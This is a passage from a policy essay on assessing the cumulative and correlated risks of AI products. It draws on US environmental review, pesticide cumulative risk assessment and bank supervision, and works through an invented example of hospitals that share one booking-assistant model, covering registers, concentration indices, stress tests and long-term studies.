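| Financial supervision | Use by financial firms | Only where it threatens the firm or its customers | Covered within finance | Empty |
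| Insurance | A policy that covers AI | Insured losses only | Insured losses only | Empty |

Four of the six cells for slow build-up are empty, and the other two depend on a developer choosing to act or on a very large platform being involved. The benefits agency that let 160 caseworkers' posts lapse would trigger none of these regimes. Its drafting system might run on a model that the AI Act covers, but the model's developer wouldn't know that the posts had lapsed.

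Other rules cover accidental correlated failure better, but mostly in finance. For hospitals, the nearest equivalent is the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which allows national authorities, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency to assess the security of critical supply chains across the EU. They could use this power to find out how many hospitals depend on the same few AI models, but the directive doesn't require them to.

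## How do other fields assess cumulative effects?

Environmental agencies, pesticide regulators and bank supervisors all deal with small sources of harm that add up. They use forms of cumulative-effects assessment, which counts an activity's effects together with those of other past, present and expected activities. Pesticide regulators and bank supervisors have produced results they can act on. For most of the period from 1978 to 2025, US environmental agencies had a broader duty to assess cumulative effects, but their results were weaker.

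### Environmental review, one project at a time

Suppose a builder wants to fill in one hectare of a 1,000-hectare wetland. Most reviewers would call the 0.1% loss minor. But after 400 approvals of one hectare each, the wetland has lost 40% of its area and may no longer hold back floods.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required US federal agencies since 1970 to study environmental effects before they approve or fund major projects. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued regulations that also made agencies consider cumulative impacts. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines a cumulative impact as the effect of a project when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever undertakes them. These actions can be "individually minor but collectively significant".

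The definition amounts to a simple sum:

cumulative effect = effect of this project + effects of other past, present and foreseeable actions

CEQ's 1997 handbook advised agencies to start with the resource at risk, such as a wetland. A reviewer would choose an area and a period, list everything besides the proposed project that fills or drains the wetland, and compare the total loss with what the wetland can withstand. Losing one hectare could then be significant if little of the wetland remained.

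Each agency added up the cumulative effects itself for the project it was reviewing. *Cumulative effects analysis to inform public land management in the United States* (Rutherford, Hammond and colleagues, 2026) examined how the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, assessed these effects in Alaska and Colorado before 2020. The Bureau's project reviews often considered cumulative effects but rarely included the citations, methods and scope that policy recommended. The broader, multi-site analyses those reviews relied on included them more often.

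Reviewers consistently covered air quality in more detail than other resources, probably because air pollution has standard units, legal limits and a network of monitors. A reviewer can therefore look up what everyone else has already emitted. Nothing comparable exists for wildlife disturbance, for example.

NEPA also never required an agency to act on the cumulative effects it found, so an agency could document serious harm and still approve the project.

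### The US rule goes, returns and goes again

CEQ repealed the definition in 2020. The new rule also excluded effects an agency had no legal power to prevent (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). CEQ restored cumulative effects in 2022 and kept them in its 2024 revision. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order behind all of CEQ's NEPA regulations, and CEQ withdrew every version of them, effective 11 April 2025.

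The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made this final in January 2026. CEQ had received 108,385 comments, most of them form letters, and none changed its conclusion. It argued that it had no authority to bind other agencies without the 1977 order, not that cumulative effects were unimportant.

In May 2025, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a proposed railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had faulted the federal railway regulator for not fully studying the extra drilling and refining at either end of the line. The Supreme Court held that the National Environmental Policy Act doesn't require an agency to study separate projects that it doesn't regulate, even if it can foresee them.

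The Court worried about delay, because agencies afraid of lawsuits had been writing longer and longer reviews. It also reasoned that an agency doesn't legally cause an effect it has no power to prevent. Article 9(3) of the EU AI Act similarly limits a provider's duties to risks the provider can reduce.

Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, objects that this makes the scope of a review depend on an agency's jurisdiction rather than a project's consequences. A long-standing NEPA principle is meant to stop agencies from avoiding a full review by splitting a project into pieces. Paterson expects agencies to get around this principle by citing the limits of their authority. For example, the State Department's 2014 review of the Keystone XL oil pipeline considered its greenhouse gas emissions together with those of another pipeline. After *Seven County*, that analysis would have been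 optional.

It is unsettled how much of the old duty to assess cumulative effects remains. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) notes that the Court did not specifically address cumulative effects. But in non-binding guidance from September 2025, quoted in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026), CEQ told agencies that they need not analyze other projects separate in time or place.

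The Department of the Interior rewrote its National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) rules in February 2026. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) describes the change as removing the requirement for cumulative impact analysis. According to JD Supra's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures*, the department maintains that it dropped only the label and still considers the same scope of effects.

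The Court's reasoning makes sense for any single agency, since a railway regulator knows little about refineries and can't close one. But if every agency assesses only the effects it has authority over, someone else has to add up the effects, and US law doesn't assign that job to anyone.

### The EU assesses whole plans

European Union Directive 2001/42/EC requires public authorities to assess their own plans and programs in areas such as energy, transport, waste and land use if these are likely to have significant environmental effects. The authority must describe cumulative effects and effects that reinforce one another, compare reasonable alternatives, consult the public before adopting the plan, and monitor its effects afterwards. EU law also requires reviews of individual projects to consider other existing and approved projects.

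The main advantage of assessing projects together is timing. Suppose planners are considering 40 wind farms in a region. If they find that the farms would together block a bird migration route, they can move ten of them before anyone has bought the land. A reviewer who first discovers the problem at the fortieth application can only refuse that one. Rutherford and colleagues' results give this approach some indirect support, since the broader American analyses were also more complete.

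The directive requires the authority only to take the assessment into account, so the authority can still approve a plan that would harm the environment. The directive also applies only when there is a plan to assess. When a thousand firms each buy an AI product, there is usually no plan and no public authority in charge of one.

### The hazard index for chemicals

Regulators usually set a safe level for one chemical at a time, but people are exposed to many at once. The hazard index is the simplest way to add them up:

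hazard index = (exposure to A ÷ safe level of A) + (exposure to B ÷ safe level of B) + …

An index above 1 means the mixture needs a closer look. Suppose a person is exposed to five substances, each at 0.3 of its safe level. Each is within its limit, but the index for the mixture is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, which is above the threshold.

Dividing by the safe level gives all substances the same unit, so they can be added. The method assumes that doses of different substances act like extra doses of the same one. This is reasonable if they all damage the liver in the same way, but the index overstates the danger if one harms the liver and another the lungs, and understates it if two substances strengthen each other's effects. Because safe levels include safety margins of different sizes, an index of 1.5 doesn't mean that anyone will fall ill.

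### What the United States did about organophosphates

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consider the combined effects of substances with "a common mechanism of toxicity" when it set limits on pesticide residues in food. EPA explained that it also had to recheck, by 2006, every limit that was in force when the law passed.

EPA started with organophosphates, insecticides that all block an enzyme the nervous system needs. EPA's *Organophosphorus Cumulative Risk Assessment* (2006) used a more exact method than the hazard index. It chose one organophosphate, methamidophos, as the standard and measured how potent the others were by comparison:

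total dose = sum of (dose of each pesticide × its potency relative to methamidophos)

If a pesticide is a quarter as potent as methamidophos, eight units of it count as two. EPA then compared the total with the dose of methamidophos that reduces the enzyme's activity in rats' brains by 10%:

margin of exposure = dose with a 10% effect ÷ total dose

EPA wanted a margin of at least 100. This allows a factor of ten in case people are more sensitive than rats, and another factor of ten because some people are more sensitive than others. To protect children, EPA also multiplied each pesticide's potency by ten, or by less only where studies of young animals justified it.

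To estimate exposure through food, EPA used the Department of Agriculture's residue tests from 1994 to 2004, which showed which pesticides occurred in the same sample, and a survey of what more than 20,000 Americans ate. Measurements of pesticides in drinking water were too patchy, so EPA modeled the levels for seven regions. It also estimated exposure at home from products such as lawn treatments and pest strips. Of the 50 organophosphates on its list, EPA included 30 in its estimates for at least one of these three routes.

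Even among people with very high exposure, almost every group had a margin of about 100 or more, including children aged three to five, who had 99. Young children in southern Florida had only 61, because the model predicted that a pesticide used on sugarcane would reach their drinking water for about 16 days a year. EPA judged this acceptable because the model assumed that every grower applied the pesticide on the same day and did not account for its breakdown during water treatment, but EPA still required tests of the water. EPA's reasons are fair, but they show that a regulator has plenty of discretion even with a numerical limit.

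EPA credited much of the low total to its earlier reviews of individual pesticides, in which it had lowered application rates and banned some uses, so the assessment itself changed less than it might seem. The 2006 deadline may have made those reviews stricter, but nobody can say by how much. The total also helped identify the largest contributors. A few uses on food crops, such as one pesticide on potatoes, accounted for much of the risk from food, so a regulator would know where a further cut would help most.

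Earthjustice, an environmental law group, later petitioned EPA to ban the remaining organophosphates and to base its assessments on a measure of harm that protects children from learning disabilities. If these pesticides affect developing brains at doses too low to change the enzyme much, EPA added up the exposures correctly but used the wrong measure of harm.

This process took ten years for one family of chemicals. The OECD notes that EPA has since used the method in several more cumulative assessments.

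### Why sound banks don't make a sound system

Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank could survive its own losses. Andrew Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, argued in 2000 that they should also supervise the system as a whole, but the rules changed little until the crisis.

For example, a bank might have assets of 100 and capital of 5 (the owners' money, which absorbs losses), and want to keep capital at 5% of assets. If it loses 1, it has assets of 99 and capital of 4. To get back to 5%, it has to shrink its assets to 80, so it sells 19 and uses the money to repay debt. This is prudent, and if only one bank does it, market prices will hardly change.

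If 20 banks with similar assets sell them in the same week to reduce their risk, prices fall. Each bank then takes a new loss and has to sell again. *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (2009), a report by Markus Brunnermeier, Andrew Crockett and three other economists, argued that banks can undermine the system by trying to make themselves safer. Adding up the banks' individual risk assessments would have missed this, because each bank assumes that others will buy what it sells.

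### Scoring and testing the largest banks

In 2011 the Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors from the major economies, published a method for identifying banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. It scores them in five equally weighted categories: size, links to other financial firms, how hard their services would be to replace, complexity, and business across borders. Leaving out some details, the formula is:

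score = average share of the large banks' total across the five categories × 10,000

Suppose a bank has 2% of the total in size, 3% in links, 4% in services that are hard to replace, 1% in complexity and 2% in cross-border business. Its average is 2.4%, so its score is 240. A bank that scores 130 or more goes on a public list of about 30 and must hold extra capital. This extra capital starts at 1% of its risk-weighted assets and rises to 1.5% at a score of 230. The committee left the highest level, 3.5%, empty to discourage banks from growing into it.

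Because the score uses shares, it shows which banks matter most but not how dangerous the whole system is. If every large bank doubled its lending to the others, all their shares would stay the same, and so would their scores.

Supervisors therefore also run joint stress tests. In 2009 the US Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American banks against the same hypothetical recession and found that ten of them together needed about $75 billion more capital. In 2024 the Bank of England asked about 50 firms, including banks, insurers and investment funds, what each would do in a market shock. It combined their answers and asked again. Some funds had planned to borrow from banks that didn't intend to lend. The hospital group made the same kind of mistake when it rated an outage as minor because it expected its neighbors to take urgent patients.

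### Has bank supervision worked?

The largest banks hold far more capital than they did before the crisis. The Financial Stability Board concluded in 2021 that the reforms aimed at these banks had made them more resilient and that the benefits clearly outweighed the costs. But many reforms took effect together, so the effect of the surcharge is hard to isolate.

Banks also respond to the score itself. Markus Behn and colleagues at the European Central Bank found that banks cut back some activities at year-end, when supervisors measure them. Giovanni Favara and colleagues found that American banks subject to the surcharge lent less to companies, which borrowed elsewhere instead. Some of the risk may therefore have moved to lenders that pay no surcharge.

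Two failures in March 2023 exposed further limits. Silicon Valley Bank wasn't on the list, but US authorities feared that its collapse would spread and used emergency powers to protect all its depositors. Credit Suisse was on the list and met its capital requirements, yet its customers withdrew their money and the Swiss government had to arrange a takeover by UBS. Neither failure led to a crisis like that of 2008. Higher capital probably helped, but so did very large emergency loans from central banks.

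### What made it possible to add up the effects

Four conditions separate the cases that produced a usable result from those that mostly didn't: a common unit, a known list of sources, a body with data from all of them, and authority to change what individual sources may do based on the total. This comparison rests on a handful of cases, so it is only a guide.

| Case | Common unit | Known sources | Body with data from all of them | Authority to act on the total |
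|---|---|---|---|---|
| US project reviews | Mainly for air quality | Each agency made its own list | None | NEPA gave none |
| EU plans | Varies by type of effect | The projects in the plan | The planning authority, for its own plan | It can change the plan |
| Organophosphates | Dose in methamidophos equivalents | Approved pesticides | EPA | EPA can lower limits and ban uses |
| Large banks | Share of large banks' activity | The largest banks | Supervisors, through the Basel Committee | National supervisors set surcharges |
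| AI products | Only for some harms | Incomplete | None, though finance comes closest | Mostly over one product or model at a time |

AI partly meets the first condition. Deaths, money and hours without service work well enough as units for correlated failures. Gradual disempowerment has no common measure like the enzyme in the rats' brains, so a caseworker's lost ability to overrule a draft can't simply be added to a voter's lost influence. AI products also change more than pesticides do. A hiring tool may run on a different model within months, while methamidophos has the same effect on the enzyme every year.

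Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require developers to restrict or withdraw the most advanced general-purpose models, and national authorities can order dangerous products off the market. But these powers apply to a fault or risk in a particular model or product. If each hospital's assistant is acceptable on its own and the danger comes from 80% of them sharing a model, no authority has a clear power to reduce that share.

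Compared with these fields, AI most lacks a list of sources of risk and a body with data from all of them. EPA knew which pesticides it had approved, and bank supervisors knew which banks they had licensed, but many AI products need no approval. The EU's database will list high-risk systems, but it wouldn't include the hospitals' simple booking assistant, and nobody outside finance has to report which model a product runs on.

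## How could AI assessments measure cumulative effects?

The practical ways to measure the cumulative effects of AI products differ mainly in how many organizations have to share what they know. The costs here are rough guesses:

| Scale | Data needed | Who holds it | Cost | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One product | Five facts about its use | The provider and the deployer | Hours | Vendor forms such as the AI FactSheet |
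| One organization | A list of its AI uses and what each runs on | Its departments and suppliers | Weeks at first, then regular updates | US federal agencies' AI inventories |
| A sector | Every organization's list and backup plans | Each organization holds its own part | A team at the supervisor, plus reporting time at each firm | The EU register of financial firms' technology contracts |
| Several years | Repeated measurements of the same people and institutions | Deployers, developers and users | Years of research | The Polish colonoscopy study |

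### Five questions about one product

Most assessments already cover what a product does and how well it works. Five more facts would let someone else include it in a total. The invented hospital group could answer like this:

| Question | Hospital group's answer | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| Which model does the product run on, and who hosts it? | Model A, on its developer's usual cloud service | The software firm |
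| How many people does it affect? | 9,000 patients a week | The hospital group |
| What does it decide without a person? | It confirms most appointments | Both |
| What happens if it stops? | Staff can handle 30% of bookings by hand, as a test in March showed | The hospital group |
| Could the hospitals stop using it? | Yes, after two months of retraining | The hospital group |

The answers have to be names and numbers. "Human fallback available" can't be used in a calculation, so the assessment should state how much of the work staff could take over. If they could handle 30% of bookings and the assistant failed for a week, 6,300 of 9,000 patients wouldn't get their bookings on time.

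To judge the harm an AI product could cause, an assessor needs to know what the product is used to decide as well as which model it uses. Saeri and colleagues give the example of a hospital and a retailer that use the same vision model. The hospital could miss skin cancers in patients with darker skin, while the retailer could lose money to people who return fake goods.

Many buyers can't answer the question about the model alone. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Only 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for systems they had built, and 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Banks face more pressure than most organizations to understand their suppliers, so a school or a small hospital probably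 knows less.

### Can probabilistic risk assessment connect products?

The five facts describe a product's place in the market but not the likelihood of a disaster. Engineers estimate that likelihood for nuclear power plants and spacecraft with probabilistic risk assessment, in which they trace the chains of events that could end in disaster and estimate the chance of each event. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the method to AI in 2025 and turned it into a spreadsheet workbook.

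The assessor goes through the AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor imagines each feature in turn at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and considers what new harm becomes possible. The harm may come from incompetence, such as a wrong diagnosis, or from competence, such as a very effective cyberattack.

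The assessor then writes out a causal pathway, working forward from the feature or backward from the harm. For misuse, a simple pathway has three links:

chance of harm = chance the capability exists × chance that someone misuses it if it exists × chance that the misuse causes harm

Multiplying invented values of 50%, 10% and 2% gives 0.1%. Test results can support the estimates for individual links. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessor could use that figure as partial evidence for the chance of misuse. The workbook has nine broad bands for likelihood and six for severity, and a table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9.

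The pathways to harm can include other products. Wisakanto and colleagues list "propagation operators", which describe how harm spreads. "Accumulation" covers small harms that add up over time, and "correlation" covers harm from many similar decisions across users or copies. In their healthcare example, a diagnostic system has a slight bias. The harm grows as more doctors use the system, spreads when other systems adopt similar models, and becomes harder to undo as medical practice comes to depend on these systems.

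An assessor could write a pathway in which one model's failure stops booking assistants at many hospitals, and patients miss urgent treatment. But the assessor would still have to find out how many hospitals use the model, because the workbook can't supply that number. The propagation operators are also optional, and Wisakanto and colleagues list methods for modeling correlated failures across AI systems as future work.

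The final report card also doesn't add risks together. It gives the highest risk level that the assessor found, so a product with 30 different level-4 risks gets the same overall result as a product with one. This usefully prevents an average from hiding the worst risk, but it also hides any build-up. The workbook keeps a full list of scenarios, and a regulator could combine the lists for many products because they all use the same scales. The regulator would have to avoid counting the same event more than once, for example when 28 hospital groups each record an outage of the same model.

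An older objection applies to the method. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that hardware safety techniques assume random failures, such as a part wearing out at a known rate. Software failures are systematic because a flaw produces the same failure under the same conditions in every copy until someone changes the design.

Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands instead of component failure rates. This avoids false precision, but different assessors may choose different bands, and Wisakanto and colleagues concede that the resulting risk levels "may not be perfectly reproducible". Khlaaf would instead begin by defining the conditions under which a system should work, because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to assess. This makes the task manageable but again limits the assessment to one product in one setting.

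The workbook was still an early test version when the paper came out. Its more thorough settings need experts from several fields and may cost too much for small organizations. The maker of a booking assistant would probably do more good by answering the five questions accurately.

### A register for one organization

An organization usually buys its AI tools one at a time, so it may not notice that several depend on the same model. A register that lists every AI use with its model, host, supplier and fallback can make these shared dependencies visible.

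Suppose the hospital group uses Model A in five tools, which handle bookings, letters, staff rotas, stock orders and meeting notes. If any one tool fails, employees need 40 extra hours a day to do its work by hand. The group can spare 80 hours a day, so each tool's assessment correctly rates its failure as manageable. But if Model A fails, all five tools stop and the group needs 200 hours a day, 120 more than it can spare. To find this shortfall, someone has to bring the five assessments together and add up the hours.

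Governments have tried public registers. US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, with exceptions for defense and intelligence. The 2024 edition listed more than 1,700 uses, over twice as many as the year before. The Netherlands has had a public register of government algorithms since December 2022. Both mainly list individual uses, so finding which ones rely on the same model takes a lot of extra work.

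For many organizations, the task would be fairly small. Wraight reports that almost half of the British financial firms surveyed had ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten heaviest users had 43% of the total. A register should also record which systems matter most, because less important tools can account for most of the growth in the total. Firms in the survey rated about 7% of their systems as highly important in 2026, down from 16% in 2024, yet the number of highly important systems rose, so the total must have more than doubled.

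Registers miss tools that employees use without permission. They also go out of date when a supplier adds AI to software the organization already owns, or switches to another model without telling its customers.

### Concentration across a sector

If a supervisor collected these registers, it could calculate how much a whole sector depends on each model. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index:

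concentration index = (share of model A)² + (share of model B)² + …

The index is 1 if everyone uses the same model and close to 0 if users are spread evenly over a great many models.

In the invented hospital example, the region has 40 hospital groups of equal size, and their booking assistants run on three models. Staff at each group can handle 30% of its bookings by hand, so if a model fails, 70% of bookings stop at the groups that use it.

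| Model | Hospital groups | Share | Share squared | Region's bookings halted if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 70% | 0.49 | 49% |
| B | 8 | 20% | 0.04 | 14% |
| C | 4 | 10% | 0.01 | 7% |
| All | 40 | 100% | 0.54 | |

(The two 49s in the first row are a coincidence. One is Model A's share multiplied by itself, and the other is its share multiplied by the 70% of bookings that staff can't handle.)

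One outage would halt almost half of the region's bookings, but no single buyer's form shows this, even if each form correctly records that an outage would halt 70% of that buyer's bookings.

Squaring the shares gives extra weight to large failures. Suppose each model fails on one day a year, and no two fail on the same day. The bookings halted over the year add up to 70% of one day's bookings, no matter how the hospitals are split among the models. But if harm grows with the square of the bookings halted at once, the yearly harm is proportional to the index. An even split among the three models would lower the index from 0.54 to 0.33 and reduce the harm by about 38%.

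A similar formula applies to errors. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) derives it for models of equal accuracy. With many users, it simplifies to:

expected loss = ½ × r × (1 + λ × ρ × concentration index)

Here r is the size of each model's typical error, ρ is how closely two users' errors match when they use the same model, and λ is the extra weight on errors that all go in the same direction.

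The paper also calculates when having some users switch to a less accurate model would reduce the total loss. Suppose everyone uses the best model, the second-best has 20% more error, and ρ is 0.5. Some switching then reduces the total loss if λ is above 0.2. But if the two models tend to make the same mistakes, switching helps less and may not help at all. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often share errors, so an index that counts each model as separate can make a sector look safer than it is.

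The index can also miss a dependency that the models share. If Models A and B run in the same cloud data centers, 36 of the 40 hospital groups depend on those data centers. The index for cloud services is then 0.82, and a cloud failure halts 63% of bookings. The index also doesn't measure fallbacks. If staff get out of practice and can handle only 20% of bookings, the failure of Model A halts 56% instead of 49%, but the index stays at 0.54.

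### Who has measured a whole sector?

Finance has come closest to measuring cumulative effects. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the top three providers' share at 44% for models, 73% for cloud services and 33% for data. The sector can look highly concentrated or fairly diverse, depending on the layer. These shares also don't show how much important work each provider supports.

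According to Wraight, outside suppliers provided 53% of the most important AI systems in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. The survey runs only every two years, and a firm can change models several times in between. The British government has designated Oracle and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as critical to the financial system, which lets regulators oversee their resilience directly. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that dependence on a few AI models poses a similar problem.

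Outsiders can build a partial map of the AI supply chain without any legal powers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started with 36 major model providers and searched the web for their deals, month by month from November 2022. The researchers used a language model to extract relationships, such as one company supplying another with a model, from more than 13,000 documents. After filtering, the map had 4,520 organizations and over 37,000 links. It can reveal indirect connections, such as ByteDance's access to OpenAI's models through a license from Microsoft.

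Cen and colleagues checked 50 random relationships by hand. They confirmed all the details for 45, found the wrong status for one and couldn't check the other four. Coverage is a bigger weakness, because public documents leave out private deals and the map is most complete around the large model providers. A hospital group that buys from a small software firm may never appear. The map also doesn't show how much work depends on each link, so nobody could use it to calculate the 49% in the hospital example.

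### Stress tests and simulated markets

A supervisor could use a joint stress test to find out whether organizations' backup plans conflict, which even a complete register doesn't show. It could tell all 40 hospital groups to assume that Model A fails for three days and to describe what they would do. Suppose each of the 28 affected groups plans to hire 20 temporary clerks. Together they would need 560, but the region's agencies have 150, so each plan would work only if few other groups needed clerks at the same time. The supervisor could then share this result and have the groups revise their plans.

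The Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how well financial firms can keep services running, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank is also preparing an exercise on how authorities would respond to several cyber incidents at once. These plans mostly concern attacks and the disruption they cause, so they may not show what would happen if a model that many banks use failed on its own. Such tests also cover only scenarios that someone thought of, and firms may overstate how well they would cope.

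Researchers can also simulate a market. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies a freight market in which AI models make choices for shippers, and prices, capacity and ratings respond to those choices. The models agreed strongly on the first day, as earlier theory predicted, but how long the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions rather than on the mix of models. A test that held prices fixed would not have shown this. A simulation is cheaper than a real trial and harms nobody, but its accuracy depends on its assumptions about how businesses react.

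### Incident reports need a register

Incident reports can reveal shared causes if they name the model and version. The AI Incident Database, which has collected public reports of harm since 2020, contains more than 1,000 incidents. It provides useful examples, but failure rates estimated from it would be unreliable because journalists don't cover every failure and nobody knows how many uses went well.

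Suppose the region's supervisor receives ten reports of booking assistants that missed an emergency, and nine involve Model A. This is only weak evidence against Model A, because 70% of the hospital groups use it. If all three models were equally safe, about seven of the ten reports would still involve Model A, and the chance of nine or more would be about 15%. Without a register, the supervisor couldn't make this comparison and might mistake Model A's wide use for a safety problem.

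### Following people and institutions over time

Assessments need to measure slow effects repeatedly. The hospitals, like the benefits agency with its drafting system, could turn off their assistants for a few hours each year to see whether staff can still handle 30% of bookings by hand.

To find out whether the assistant causes any decline, researchers also need a comparison group. Suppose 20 hospital groups adopt the assistant in 2028 and the other 20 wait until 2030. Before adoption, staff at all of them can handle 60% of bookings by hand. By 2030 the figure is 35% at the early adopters and 55% at the others. The estimated effect is:

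(35 − 60) − (55 − 60) = −20 percentage points

The other five points of the early adopters' decline probably have another cause, such as a shortage of clerks. The estimate assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the assistant, which is more believable if the early adopters are chosen at random.

Studies of individual users have mostly been short. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* cites research in which people used AI companions over a week and felt less lonely just after each use. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025), at MIT and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. The participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. We can't infer much from either result about the effects of several years of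 use.

Li, Jiang and Liu cite a study in which social media use was associated with better well-being for some adolescents, worse well-being for others, and little difference for the rest. Researchers therefore need to follow the same people over time. They also can't treat each question to a chatbot as independent, because the chatbot's previous answer may have influenced it. An evaluation that uses long conversations but scores only the final answer would still miss this influence.

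Usage data provide further evidence. Anthropic reported that the share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39% between about January and August 2025. Few other figures measure delegation, but this one covers only one company's users, and the mix of users may have changed over the period. Saeri and colleagues cite broader figures from the US Census Bureau. AI use among companies with at least 250 employees rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August, compared with 22% of all businesses. These figures don't show what the companies use AI for.

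*The Iceberg Index* (2025) estimates how much of each US state's work, measured by wages, AI could affect. It also uses a concentration index to show whether a few industries account for most of that work. This could help researchers decide where to begin a long study, but the estimate doesn't show how much of the work employers have actually given to AI.

Long studies are expensive, participants drop out, and developers may replace the model before the results arrive. The results could still be useful if the effect comes mainly from handing the task to an AI rather than from the quirks of one model, as may be the case with lost skills.

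### What stays out of reach

Human influence still has no agreed unit, and a single score would hide the judgment of how much weight to give each kind of influence. It's better to report measures separately, such as how many AI decisions staff overrule and how many tasks an organization can take back from AI.

Cause and effect are also hard to establish once everyone has adopted AI, because no comparison group is left. Researchers can't go back and test how well staff worked before adoption, so baseline measurements are urgent even where there is no sign of harm yet.

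A good unit of measurement doesn't help much if companies keep the data secret. Carbon emissions have a standard unit, and *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) reports that Google's were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019. But the paper says that corporate secrecy and rapid technical change prevent precise estimates of AI's environmental harm, and it calls for standard measures and independent checks. There is a better reason to keep secret which models hospitals use, since a public map of which hospitals rely on the same models would help attackers choose a target. A supervisor could keep the map confidential and publish only the totals, though outside researchers then couldn't check them.

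Firms can also improve their reported figures without reducing the risk, as some banks do before supervisors measure them. Suppose the 28 hospital groups that use Model A sign backup contracts for Model B and report that they depend half on each. The index would fall from 0.54 to about 0.44, but every booking would still go through Model A, and nobody would have tested switching to Model B. The supervisor could instead count the bookings each model handled last month and have some hospitals switch on an unannounced day.

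## Should product assessments cover catastrophic risk?

A supervisor can measure how much a sector depends on one model only if organizations report which models they use. Reporting takes staff time, and each product barely affects the harms in question. But most objections to covering catastrophic risk apply only if assessors have to judge that risk, for example by deciding whether a hospital's booking assistant could contribute to a catastrophe. Those objections don't apply if the hospital only has to report which model the assistant runs on.

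### The case for leaving it out

The most serious objection comes from scholars who want more attention to AI's effects on society. They favor a "sociotechnical" approach, which traces a harm to the combination of technology, people and institutions that produces it. Under their proposal, each deployer would start from the harms its own use could cause and work backwards to ways of preventing them, without going through every possible AI risk. Policymakers would map the wider system, with help from outside experts.

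One reason is that a hospital can find out whether its assistant misses descriptions of chest pain, but it has no staff who can estimate the risk of an engineered pandemic. Its answer would be a guess or copied from the vendor. Thousands of small organizations also lack the capacity to repeat the same difficult analysis. Online platforms already rely on shared expert work to detect images of child sexual abuse. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US nonprofit, has experts identify the images and shares digital fingerprints of them, which platforms use to find and remove copies.

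The decision about how much catastrophic risk a country should accept also needs legitimacy, because it affects everyone in the country. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who study how private bodies set public standards, argue that this work requires independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity. Firms often have the expertise and the capacity, but they aren't independent and they don't represent the public, so a software firm's compliance officer is poorly placed to make the decision.

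These are good reasons not to ask deployers to judge catastrophic risk, but weaker reasons to ask them nothing. Policymakers can't map a system without knowing which organizations use which models, and much of that information exists only inside the organizations.

If every form included a question about catastrophe, almost every assessor could truthfully write "negligible", and a regulator couldn't use 10,000 such answers to estimate the total risk. Critics cited by Hacker and colleagues complain that the AI Act's systemic-risk duties already amount to "risk theatre", an appearance of control that leaves the real risks uncertain. Others fear that overlapping laws will make firms assess the same risk several times. The remedy is to ask for names and numbers, which a regulator can check and add up, and to accept one answer for several laws.

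Paperwork burdens small firms most. A forty-hour duty would take one person in a firm of five a full working week, but a company with 5,000 employees would hardly notice it. Some small providers might give up, and their customers might move to the largest suppliers, which could make the sector even more dependent on a few models. A two-hour duty avoids most of this. Exempting the smallest firms would too, but many of them may build on the same model, and the exemption would hide that.

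The hospital's risk officer also has limited time, and any hours spent on engineered pandemics are unavailable for testing whether the assistant works for patients who write in a second language. The language problem will probably hurt patients this year, whereas the pandemic scenario may never involve the hospital. The best reply is that questions about shared dependence also help the hospital's own patients. Finding out how many bookings staff can handle by hand prepares the hospital for an ordinary outage as well as a regional one.

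### The case for covering it

Only the deployer knows how it uses a product and what the product has replaced. A model's developer can count requests, but it can't tell whether a hospital still employs clerks who could take over from the product. Nobody can measure how well the clerks worked once they have left, so even the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect helps only if somebody measures their work before then.

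Surveys are a good way to estimate how concentrated a market is, but a poor way to find a particular chain of dependence, which is a reason not to rely on them alone. The Bank of England has learned a lot about concentration by surveying financial firms every two years, without lengthening any product assessment. But suppose two of a region's 40 hospital groups rely on each other in an emergency and use the same model. A random sample of one group in ten would include both of them less than 1% of the time.

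Fairness is another reason for firms to report their dependence on a model. A software firm that builds on Model A saves money by not maintaining an alternative, while patients across the region bear part of the resulting risk. It seems reasonable that the firm should at least pay for the two hours that reporting takes. The firm could answer that patients benefit from a cheaper service, and that the model's developer profits more than anyone. Those are reasons to share the cost differently, perhaps by charging the developer most of it, but not to exempt the firm entirely.

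### Can an act be wrong if it makes no noticeable difference?

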